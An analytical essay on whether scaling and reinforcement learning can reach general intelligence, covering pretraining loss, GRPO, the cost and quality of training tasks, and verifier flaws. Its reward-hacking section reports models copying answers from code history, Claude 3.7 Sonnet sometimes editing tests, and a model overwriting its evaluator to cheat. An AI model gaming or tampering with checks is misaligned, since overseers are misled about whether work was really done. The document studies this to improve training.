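# Remaining obstacles to general intelligence after progress in scaling and reinforcement learning

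## What scaling and reinforcement learning have achieved, and what general intelligence would still require

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth of human ability, unlike a single-purpose system such as a chess program. The nearest candidates today are large language models, which are neural networks that take in text, and often images, and produce text, including computer code and commands to other software. Two methods account for most of their progress. Developers first train a model to predict text, using more data and computing power with each generation, which is called scaling. They then train it by trial and error on tasks whose results a program can check, which is a form of reinforcement learning (RL).

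Scaling and reinforcement learning were both still yielding gains at the end of 2026. Some people in the field expect more of the same to lead to general intelligence. Others think that something is missing, such as the ability to learn a new job from a little experience, and that more of this training will not provide it.

### Pretraining

Training to predict text is called pretraining. It starts from a network whose weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output, are random. A program cuts a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs the network over it. At each position the network gives every possible next token a probability. The program looks up the token that really comes next and nudges the weights so that this token would have received a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss, averaged over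 N tokens:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(actual token | all the tokens before it)

A loss of zero would mean that the network had given every correct token a probability of 1. Real text is not that predictable, so the lowest achievable loss is above zero, but nobody knows its value. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

A network predicts the next line of a proof better if it has learned some mathematics, so this procedure stores a good deal of knowledge in the weights without specifying subjects such as chemistry or law. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as building a compressor and regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from it.

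His post also gave figures that outsiders rarely see, the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on this set, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models are below 0.8. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is customary, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% to 40% and then past 45%. Pachocki associates losses below 0.8 with new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, even though the gains look small. He adds that it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

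The measured decline sped up in early 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found a fall of about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) takes the data as support for the claim in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. However, the data come from one company and one small collection of code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that a change in how OpenAI's models cut text into tokens may have distorted the curve, and the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that its shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, according to a curve its chief science officer published in reply, so the evidence for a decline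 does not come from OpenAI alone.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), reinforcement learning then teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant, among other things. When an automatic check decides the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

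A coding task shows the steps. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses a similar task in his June 2026 essay, but the details here are invented. A developer takes a working program that displays tables and removes the feature that exports a table to a file. The developer then puts the rest into a container, a sealed copy of a computer system that can be reset at will, and writes an instruction to restore the export feature.

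The container is part of the environment. An environment consists of a state (here, the current files), the actions the model may take (open a file, edit it, run a command), the rules by which actions change the state, and the tasks set in it. The model works through a harness, which is software that passes it the contents of files and the output of commands and carries out the commands it writes. The model reads the code, writes a function, runs it, gets an error message, tries again and eventually signals that it is finished. This whole attempt is called a rollout. A verifier then scores the rollout. Here, the verifier is a program that runs tests the model has not seen and returns 1 if the exported file is right and 0 if it is not.

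One attempt teaches the model very little, so the developer starts a thousand, each in an identical copy of the container. Suppose 120 pass. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.12. In a common version of the method, the training program subtracts this average from each reward, which gives +0.88 for a success and −0.12 for a failure. It then shifts the weights to make the tokens of the successes more probable and those of the failures less probable, in proportion to these numbers. If all the attempts pass or all fail, the numbers are all zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

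Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) assigns one reward to a whole attempt, which may contain hundreds of actions. If a successful attempt includes three pointless detours, they are rewarded too. Separating the actions that helped from those that didn't requires comparing many attempts at the same task, which is one reason RLVR needs so many.

The model's weights do not change during an attempt. The model holds whatever it finds out about the software in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Improvement within a session, from what the model has read and done there, is called in-context learning. Context windows have become large. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has a 1,000,000-token window, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The window's contents are lost when the session ends, unless the harness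 saves notes or a developer later trains a model on the record.

### How far the two methods have carried

Any single benchmark is a poor guide to progress over several years, because models tend to reach the top score within one to three. Epoch AI, a research institute, therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem in writing before they answer, scored 137 in September 2024. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 166. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models that do not reason in this way. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and three new Gemini 4 models came out in November 2026. Fable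 5.2 leads a separate index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-6.2 Astra is second, five points above GPT-6 Astra, which came out eleven weeks earlier, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

It is harder to say how much of this is due to RL and how much to pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that in OpenAI's loss data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same pretraining loss despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from work done after pretraining. That fits the ECI, where Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on RL, although the acceleration began five months before o1-mini was released. In 2026 the pretraining loss began to fall quickly again, so the newest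 models have gained from both methods.

These high-scoring models are not yet interchangeable with staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the institute's index, met its standard for an employee.

### Two definitions of general intelligence

Whether any obstacles remain depends on how general intelligence is defined. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's newer principles put less weight on AGI, but the charter's definition is still a convenient standard because it concerns what a system can do, regardless of how it acquired its abilities or how much training that took.

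ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of general intelligence, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who adopted the term before the companies did, holds a similar view. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn much better.

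A system could satisfy the charter's definition of AGI but not ARC Prize's. A company could build environments for accountancy, contract law, programming and several hundred other occupations, and train one model on millions of attempts in each until it outperforms people at most paid work, which would make it AGI under the charter. A biologist might then want the model's help with a task that Patel describes in an earlier essay: deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one, given how her laboratory prepares its slides. A new technician might learn to do this after a morning of being corrected. If the model needs ten thousand labelled images and a separate training run, it fails ARC Prize's definition because it learns far less efficiently than the technician, even though it may end up more accurate. It will have the same problem at the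 next laboratory, which stains its slides differently.

When Patel heard about the macrophages at a dinner, an AI researcher there replied that image classification is a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that this reply misses what makes human workers valuable, which is that nobody has to build a training pipeline for each small part of their job. He thinks most jobs are full of such parts, which vary between firms and from day to day, and that a fixed set of skills trained in advance could not automate even one job completely. If he is right, my imaginary company never reaches the charter's standard, and the two definitions differ much less in practice than on paper. They would differ in practice too if most of the economic value lies in work that is similar everywhere.

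### The laboratories' bet

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel writes that he thinks the leading laboratories are betting that a model trained to accomplish millions of verifiable tasks across thousands of diverse environments will acquire general habits of problem-solving, such as making progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. Under this bet, such a model would be AGI, or nearly. The industry analysts Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) had also found, in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, that the laboratories were intent on increasing the computing power they devote to RL.

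Dwarkesh Patel is sceptical of the bet, but he presents a good case for it. He grants that during training, models learn perhaps a millionth as efficiently as people do. The bet's supporters answer that a laboratory pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. They argue that the model's ability to learn within a session is what matters, and that this has been improving with more RL. They give a similar answer to the complaint that a model's weights don't change after release. An employee may need six months to become useful, and a long enough context window could hold six months of experience.

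The bet is looser than an argument. What follows is a reconstruction of the premises it needs, and the numbering is not Patel's:

1. Developers can supply enough tasks with sound checks, including for work whose quality is hard to check.
2. Machines can build the environments.
3. The skills that a model acquires there transfer to work on which nobody trained it.
4. The resulting system adapts to environments that are unfamiliar to it.
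5. It can learn where it gets only a few attempts.
6. It keeps what it learns, or does not need to.

An obstacle is a reason to doubt one of these premises, which are not independent. If transfer is strong, a modest number of environments may be enough, and it matters less who builds them. If transfer is weak, the tasks have to cover nearly everything that people do, and only machines could build environments on that scale. The definition also matters, because someone who uses only the charter's definition can tolerate a good deal of failure on the fourth and fifth premises, provided that most paid work is familiar and repetitive enough.

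In an essay of December 2025, Patel notes that laboratories pay an entire supply chain of companies for environments that teach models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He objects to the whole plan, arguing that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. People do not practise in advance with every piece of software they might one day need. Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who came to expect a longer wait for AGI for similar reasons. Millidge argues that if models need this much expert effort, they probably lack the core of learning that an AGI must have.

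The first half of the dilemma is the weaker one. Even a superb learner would benefit from already knowing how to use a browser, since teaching this once takes less work than teaching it in every session, and Patel concedes this for common tools. A more fundamental reply, from the comments under his essay, is that training in enough varied environments might teach models to act in the world, much as pretraining on enormously varied text gave them a common-sense grasp of it that nobody taught them item by item. The result could be an agent that works things out as it goes and takes notes. On this view, the Excel exercises help produce the learner, so they have a purpose even if the finished learner would not have needed them.

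Patel would point to what the laboratories buy. A consultant's skill with slides contributes nothing to automating AI research, and a company that expected its models to learn such skills on their own would not pay to train them. I find this suggestive but not strong, because a company with customers has reason to buy training environments for Excel this year, whatever it expects of its models in three years.

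The second half, that AGI is not imminent without learning on the job, again depends on the definition of AGI. The same commenter imagines a large group of AI agents that notices which skills it lacks, builds environments to practice them in, trains there and updates the shared model. Each skill might take a thousand times the data that a person needs, but with tens of thousands of copies the group could still learn faster than people do. Such a group might count as AGI by the charter's standard even if no member learns as a person does. The commenter adds that the group could not learn to win a war this way, because it cannot send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

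That limit is an obstacle in the strictest sense, because repeating a real election is impossible in principle. To take Patel's example, nobody can rerun the 1948 Texas Senate race a thousand times with one decision changed. A model might still become good at politics another way, and the obvious candidate is transfer from other domains.

More often, "obstacle" means that something is possible but takes too much labour or computing power. Amazon would block thousands of models from practising on its checkout page, so developers build copies of common websites and applications. Patel describes this as slow, labour-intensive work, and he expects it to get much easier once models can write the copies themselves. Estimates of these requirements also go out of date. Patel's December essay cites Ord's calculation that RL would need about a million times more computing power to give a boost comparable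 to one GPT generation. If that holds, progress through RL alone would become too expensive. But Ord extrapolated from a few published charts of OpenAI's early reasoning models, and a more efficient training method would change the estimate.

Some obstacles are questions that nobody has yet answered by measurement. Patel puts transfer in this group. He calls it an open empirical question whether laboratories would get a general, human-like intelligence within the context window if they spent a trillion dollars on environments instead of the billions they spend now. His doubts are a reason to run the test, but they don't by themselves justify predicting that the approach will fail.

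## The supply of tasks that can be checked automatically

The laboratories' bet depends on developers being able to supply enough tasks with sound checks. Public code repositories record a vast number of fixed bugs, often with a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. But few of these make good training tasks as they stand, because a useful task has to meet four conditions. The earlier example of the program from which a developer has removed the export feature can illustrate them.

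The verifier must accept every correct export function, however the model wrote it, and reject every incorrect one. The task must be hard enough that the model fails on some attempts, but easy enough that it succeeds on others. The task must also resist reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that the task's author did not intend. For example, if the developer left the program's version history in the container, the model can copy the old export code from it. Finally, the task must be new to the model. The model learns little from passing if it has already trained on twenty similar deletions, or if it read this program during pretraining and can recite the missing code.

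Even a small set of training questions can take a lot of computing power to assemble. According to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), a report by the firm SemiAnalysis, one stage of RL for Alibaba's Qwen model used fewer than 4,000 questions with answers. The developers wanted questions that they had not used in an earlier phase, that covered many subfields, and that were as hard as possible while still within the model's reach. Finding such questions takes heavy filtering and many trial runs.

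### Why difficulty matters

The need for intermediate difficulty follows from the arithmetic of a widely used training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model makes G attempts at the same task. Attempt i earns a reward rᵢ, and the training program computes its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

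In the export task, where 120 of 1,000 attempts passed, the standard deviation is about 0.325. Dividing by it turns the +0.88 for each success into an advantage of +2.71 and the −0.12 for each failure into −0.37. This gives rare outcomes more weight. For example, a single success among 64 attempts has an advantage of +7.94, and each of the 63 failures has −0.13.

The advantages in a group always add up to zero, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, so the method learns only from differences between attempts. When all 64 pass or all 64 fail, every advantage is zero, and the laboratory has paid for 64 attempts that do not change the model at all. (The standard deviation is then zero too, so in practice programmers add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.)

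If the attempts are independent and the model's pass rate is p, they all pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group is what remains:

P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
| 70% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
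| 99% | 8% | 15% | 47% |

With 64 attempts, a task that the model solves 2% of the time usually gives some signal, but one it solves 0.1% of the time rarely does. Barber and Denain questioned 18 people in the field for Epoch AI in 2026, and several gave a similar threshold: a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that the model never solves may be impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer.

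One of the 18 suggested discarding a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. The formula doesn't justify this, because at that rate a group of 64 attempts is practically certain to include both passes and failures. The better reason is that the model has little left to gain from the task. *Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the improvement from one update is roughly proportional to p(1 − p)², where p is the pass rate. This is largest when the model passes a third of the time and less than half as large at 70%, so the same computing power improves the model more on a harder task.

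Li and colleagues also measured how a fixed set of tasks becomes less useful as a model trains on it. They trained a small mathematics model on about 17,000 problems, with a group of eight attempts at each. Early on, up to 95% of the groups contained only failed attempts. As the model improved, the share containing only successful attempts rose to 40%, and by the thousandth training step only about 20% of the attempts still contributed to the update.

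One remedy is to discard groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail, and draw more tasks until the batch is full. With this change, the system in *DAPO* (2025) scored 50 on a mathematics competition, up from 42. But it also uses up tasks faster, and *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it discards nearly all the hardest tasks, which narrows training to problems of medium difficulty. Li and colleagues instead keep the total number of attempts fixed and shift them towards hard tasks, giving some of these tasks 93 attempts each. This improved average scores by 2–4 points. A task with a pass rate of 1% needs 100 attempts on average to produce a mixed group, and 229 for a 90% chance of one. A laboratory can therefore get more training out of its hard tasks by paying for more attempts. More attempts do not help much with easy tasks, because the model has little left to learn from them.

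When the model's pass rate on a task is zero, more attempts don't help, because there are no successes to reinforce. But training on easier, related tasks can raise the pass rate above zero, which is why one researcher told Barber and Denain that a good collection of tasks increases smoothly in difficulty. As the model improves, tasks stop being useful for training and have to be replaced with harder ones.

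### What the laboratories buy

Most of the environments that Barber and Denain describe are copies of something people use at work. One is a replica of Airbnb, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. Another is a spreadsheet program, where it has to build a pivot table of revenue by region. A replica like this can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment more often holds just one, because setting up a repository in a particular state takes little work.

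The interviewees mostly gave prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, but a few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000. Barber and Denain cite SemiAnalysis's figure of about $20,000 for a simple copy of a website, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a product such as Slack at about $300,000. Exclusive rights make a deal four or five times as expensive. Apart from SemiAnalysis's figure, these prices come from a small number of unnamed people, some of whom sell environments, so they are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

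They still allow a rough comparison with the bet, which requires millions of tasks. In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $1,000 a task, and ignoring the replicas, $1 billion would buy a million tasks. Several companies spending at that rate would reach the required number in a few years, though the number of tasks is not all that matters.

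Mathematics and programming tasks came first because they were the easiest to check. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other abilities. Much of the growth is now in office workflows, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Another founder expected these to "explode" because they are valuable and quantifiable. Many office tasks leave a database in a definite state. In an example from *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a model handles a customer's return, and the verifier compares the shop's records with what they should contain after a correct refund. Training on tasks like this is closer to the "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter than training on competition problems.

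Interviewees said the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while producing more tasks. One founder said that finding experts is not especially hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Buyers have to make sure that contractors aren't just submitting a language model's output and that someone has verified each task. Many website replicas are useless because their makers had a model generate them and the results are full of bugs. Another founder said that the company's revenue was limited only by the difficulty of making more tasks that met the required standard.

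Reward hacking makes quality control harder than ordinary software testing. Normal users don't search an expense system for ways to make a false report look complete, but a model that makes thousands of attempts will find one if it exists, and training will reinforce its use. Interviewees described models that looked up the solution online or found it in later versions of the code that the task's author had left in the repository. Building a verifier that withstands this takes many rounds of revision. Barber and Denain note that reward hacking remains a top concern even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

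### What a task costs after purchase

A laboratory may spend more on the compute to train on a task than on buying the task. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), written for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, gives an example. Each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, so one attempt costs $7.50 and a group of 64 costs $480. If the laboratory uses the task five times across experiments and full training runs, the total is $2,400.

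Each input is open to question. The three took the price from what xAI charged customers for output from its Grok 4 model, reasoning that a laboratory could have sold the computing power instead of training with it. The 500,000 tokens are a forecast based on their August 2025 estimate of 100,000 tokens for advanced tasks and an assumption of fivefold growth within a year. They credit the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, but that number comes from *DeepSeekMath*. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives 16 attempts per question for R1-Zero, the version trained by RL alone. With 16 attempts, the total drops from $2,400 to $600. But 64 may be realistic for leading laboratories, since some of Barber and Denain's interviewees look for one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

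Erdil and colleagues infer from this that buying cheap tasks costs more in the end. The value of computing power depends on the quality of the task it is used for, so a laboratory that spends $2,400 on running a task and only $100 on making it wastes most of the $2,400 if the task is poor. Suppose, using invented failure rates, that half of all $100 tasks are useless, compared with a tenth of $1,000 tasks. Including computing power, each useful task then costs $5,000 if the laboratory buys the $100 tasks and about $3,800 if it buys the $1,000 ones.

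The result depends on when the laboratory notices that a task is useless. If it drops the task after one run, the figures fall to about $3,100 and $3,600, and the cheap tasks become the better choice. An impossible task is easy to notice because every attempt fails. A task whose tests accept wrong solutions is much harder to notice because, like a good task, it produces mixed groups and a rising pass rate. The case for expensive tasks is therefore strongest for this second kind of defect. Mechanize profits if laboratories accept the argument. The prices that Barber and Denain collected are mostly below the few thousand dollars per task that Erdil and colleagues expected.

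### How often careful checks are wrong

Outsiders cannot inspect the laboratories' private tasks, so the nearest substitute is public benchmarks built in the same way, especially SWE-bench Verified. Each of its problems comes from a bug report in an open-source Python project. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI made the set in 2024 by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. This review was probably at least as careful as the checking most training tasks get.

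OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a re-examination of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required implementation details that the description did not specify. For example, the tests for one problem, which involves improving how a diagram tool handles type annotations, import a function named `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests covered features that the description had not requested. One description mentions a single bug in a mathematics function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

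The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for a strong model, and amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. The difference matters for training because developers look for tasks with low pass rates. A task can have a low pass rate because it is hard or because its tests reject good solutions, so a search for hard tasks also collects broken ones. This gets worse as models improve, because they solve more of the sound tasks and broken ones make up a larger share of those left unsolved.

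The audit also found that some tasks were not new to the model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the engineers considered nearly impossible to solve from the description. The tests for one of these require a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Training on a task like this would reward the model for remembering a particular piece of software.

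OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation later that year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The best models' pass rate on this set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so such tasks would also have soon lost their value for training.

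Most of the faults in these audits make a test too strict, partly because OpenAI chose problems that a model had failed, and auditing those cannot reveal tests that let wrong solutions through. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found many tests that barely check the required function. In one task, users should be able to register without an email address, yet the tests always supply one. Another test passes only if the code gives a wrong answer, because the benchmark's makers copied it from a version of the project that still contained a mistake its developers had not yet noticed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which an automated attacker found a wrong solution that passed the tests for 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from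 its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### What a wrong check teaches

A verifier can err by rejecting a correct attempt (a false rejection) or accepting an incorrect one (a false acceptance).

A false rejection mostly wastes good work. If the tests reject every correct solution, all the attempts fail and the model learns nothing. If they accept only solutions with the expected function name, the model learns to guess common function names. Checks on mathematical answers often make this kind of error because the same number can be written in many ways. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, which found that 38.5% were correct. Repairing such errors raised a trained model's score modestly, from 51.8 to 54.5. *Reinforcement Learning with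 Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tests a repair that takes little compute, in which a language model rechecks the answers that the rule-based check has rejected.

A false acceptance gives a wrong solution a positive advantage. How much damage this does depends on whether the model can bring it about at will. Suppose first that the errors are random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two error rates in one number:

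J = 1 − (rate of false acceptances) − (rate of false rejections)

J is the share of good solutions a verifier passes minus the share of bad ones it passes. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that ignores the quality of the work has J = 0. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model of GRPO, correct solutions come to dominate whenever J is above zero, though more slowly when J is small, and incorrect ones dominate when it is below zero. A verifier that passes 10% of bad solutions and fails 30% of good ones has J = 0.6, so training with it would still work. Rad and colleagues found the same boundary when they trained a small model to write Python and corrupted its rewards at random. Other experiments gave broadly consistent results. When researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, one model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards, but another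 model collapsed with only 30% reversed.

Errors in real tests are systematic. If a test misses a case, it misses it every time, so a model that finds the gap can use it on every attempt. In an experiment on arithmetic problems, researchers made the verifier accept any response that contained the word "python". The model trained with this verifier solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% after training with a verifier that lacked the flaw. When such a trick worked only half the time, the model did not adopt it.

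The advantage formula explains this result. A trick that always passes gets the same advantage as a correct solution, so if the model finds the trick more often, training reinforces it more. The risk is greatest on hard tasks, where correct solutions are rare. If the only pass in a group of 64 is a cheat, it gets the full advantage of +7.94. A sound verifier therefore matters most on the tasks from which the model has the most left to learn.

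Some models tamper with the verifier. Patel and AJ report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, sometimes edited the tests instead of fixing its code. They say Anthropic greatly reduced this behaviour in Claude 4 by improving its environments and monitoring. In an experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, a small model that could overwrite its evaluator ended up cheating in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems.

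Lenient tests do not always have such effects. In another study, incomplete unit tests inflated the reward during training by about 8 points but made almost no difference to accuracy on separate problems, presumably because the model found no trick that worked across many tasks. Stricter tests can also reject correct solutions. When language models wrote stricter tests for coding tasks, 61.9% of the tests rejected even the reference solution.

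### Money, expert labour or ideas

Money for buying tasks is probably not the limit at present. The $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending is small compared with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing power for research and development in 2026, even allowing for the difference in size between the companies. The case for money as the limit is stronger if it includes the cost of attempts, because models need harder tasks as they improve, and harder tasks take longer attempts and more of them. A task with a 1% pass rate needs 229 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success and one failure. At Mechanize's $7.50 per attempt, that costs about $1,700 for one update on one task.

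The evidence that labour limits the supply is more direct, since people who make and buy environments say quality control holds them back. The audits suggest why. After three independent reviewers had checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified, at least 16% of the problems were still defective, and finding those defects took at least six more reviewers per problem. If each review takes an hour, six reviews for each of a million tasks would take about 3,000 working years. A rich industry can pay for that, but it also has to train and supervise the reviewers, and hiring them faster makes supervision worse. Agents may reduce the need for human reviewers, because OpenAI's agents found most of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro that its engineers did, and OpenAI says such flaws are easier to detect than they were a short time ago. Agents could also generate tasks, but those would need checking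 too.

Adding reviewers does not help when nobody knows what to check for. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs may pass the same unit tests, although some are better designed than others. Even if a reviewer confirms that the tests are correct, the model will still learn to write code that passes them but is hard to maintain. To reward good design, developers need a way to score it, and they usually have another model judge the code, though a model is easier to fool than a test.

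Developers can probably supply enough tasks for work with a definite end state, such as issuing a refund or fixing a bug, if they spend enough money. How quickly they can do so depends on how fast skilled people can check the tasks. Buying many more tasks would not help when work can pass the check without being done well, because developers would first need new ideas for how to check it.

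## Work whose quality is hard to check

A program can check whether a refund is correct because the refund leaves a shop's records in a definite state. The results of most professional work are harder to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that some tasks take far less effort to check than to solve, which he calls the asymmetry of verification. A hard Sudoku can take an hour to fill in, but a program can check the finished grid immediately. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Other work takes longer to check than to do. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes moments, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

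Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to solve it. Training is easier when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and the check ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them. His evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them. This evidence is limited because, as Wei notes, benchmarks that are hard to score rarely become popular, so there are few hard-to-check benchmark tasks on which anyone could have seen progress.

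| Work | How someone could check it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | A program applies the rules to every row, column and box | Nothing |
| Formal proof | A proof checker tests every step | Very little, though a huge proof can take many hours |
| Legal brief | Another lawyer reads it, or a court decides the case | Costly and partly disputed: reading takes expert time, and a good brief can lose a weak case |
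| Research plan | Specialists review it, or a team carries it out | Disputed if specialists review it, slow and costly if a team tries it |
| National policy | Analysts compare the results with a forecast of what would otherwise have happened | Missing: no second copy of the country exists, and people disagree about the goals |

Most work has some parts that are easy to check and others that are hard. A program can confirm that the cases cited in a legal brief exist, but not that the argument is the best one available. Wei gives the example of a site like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write, although any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Checking whether the site is secure, or whether another engineer could maintain the code, takes much longer and requires more than using the site.

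Wei also points out that preparation can make a task easier to check. Someone with the answer key to a mathematics competition can mark each entry in seconds. Developers have tried to prepare harder tasks in a similar way by having experts state a theorem precisely, write marking criteria, or grade examples from which a model learns to grade.

### Formal proof

Mathematicians normally check each other's proofs by reading them, which can take months. Formal proofs remove the need for most of this reading. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, generally by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, the most prominent system for this, someone writes the theorem in a programming language. A person or a model then writes the proof in the same language,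 and a small program called the kernel checks each step. A model could be trained with a reward of 1 if the kernel accepts its proof and 0 otherwise.

This check has the first four of Wei's properties. It lacks the fifth because the kernel rejects a proof with one gap just as it rejects a proof with fifty. However, a model can split a long argument into lemmas and have the kernel check each one separately.

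The largest test so far concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers, have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the company's model Claude. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that he guided the work towards a situation like a simpler one he had already studied, and that Claude then far outpaced him. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, he released a four-page note and 175,187 Lean files containing about 17 million lines of code and 819,000 theorems and lemmas. He admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

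A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have weakened the question. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept an invalid proof.

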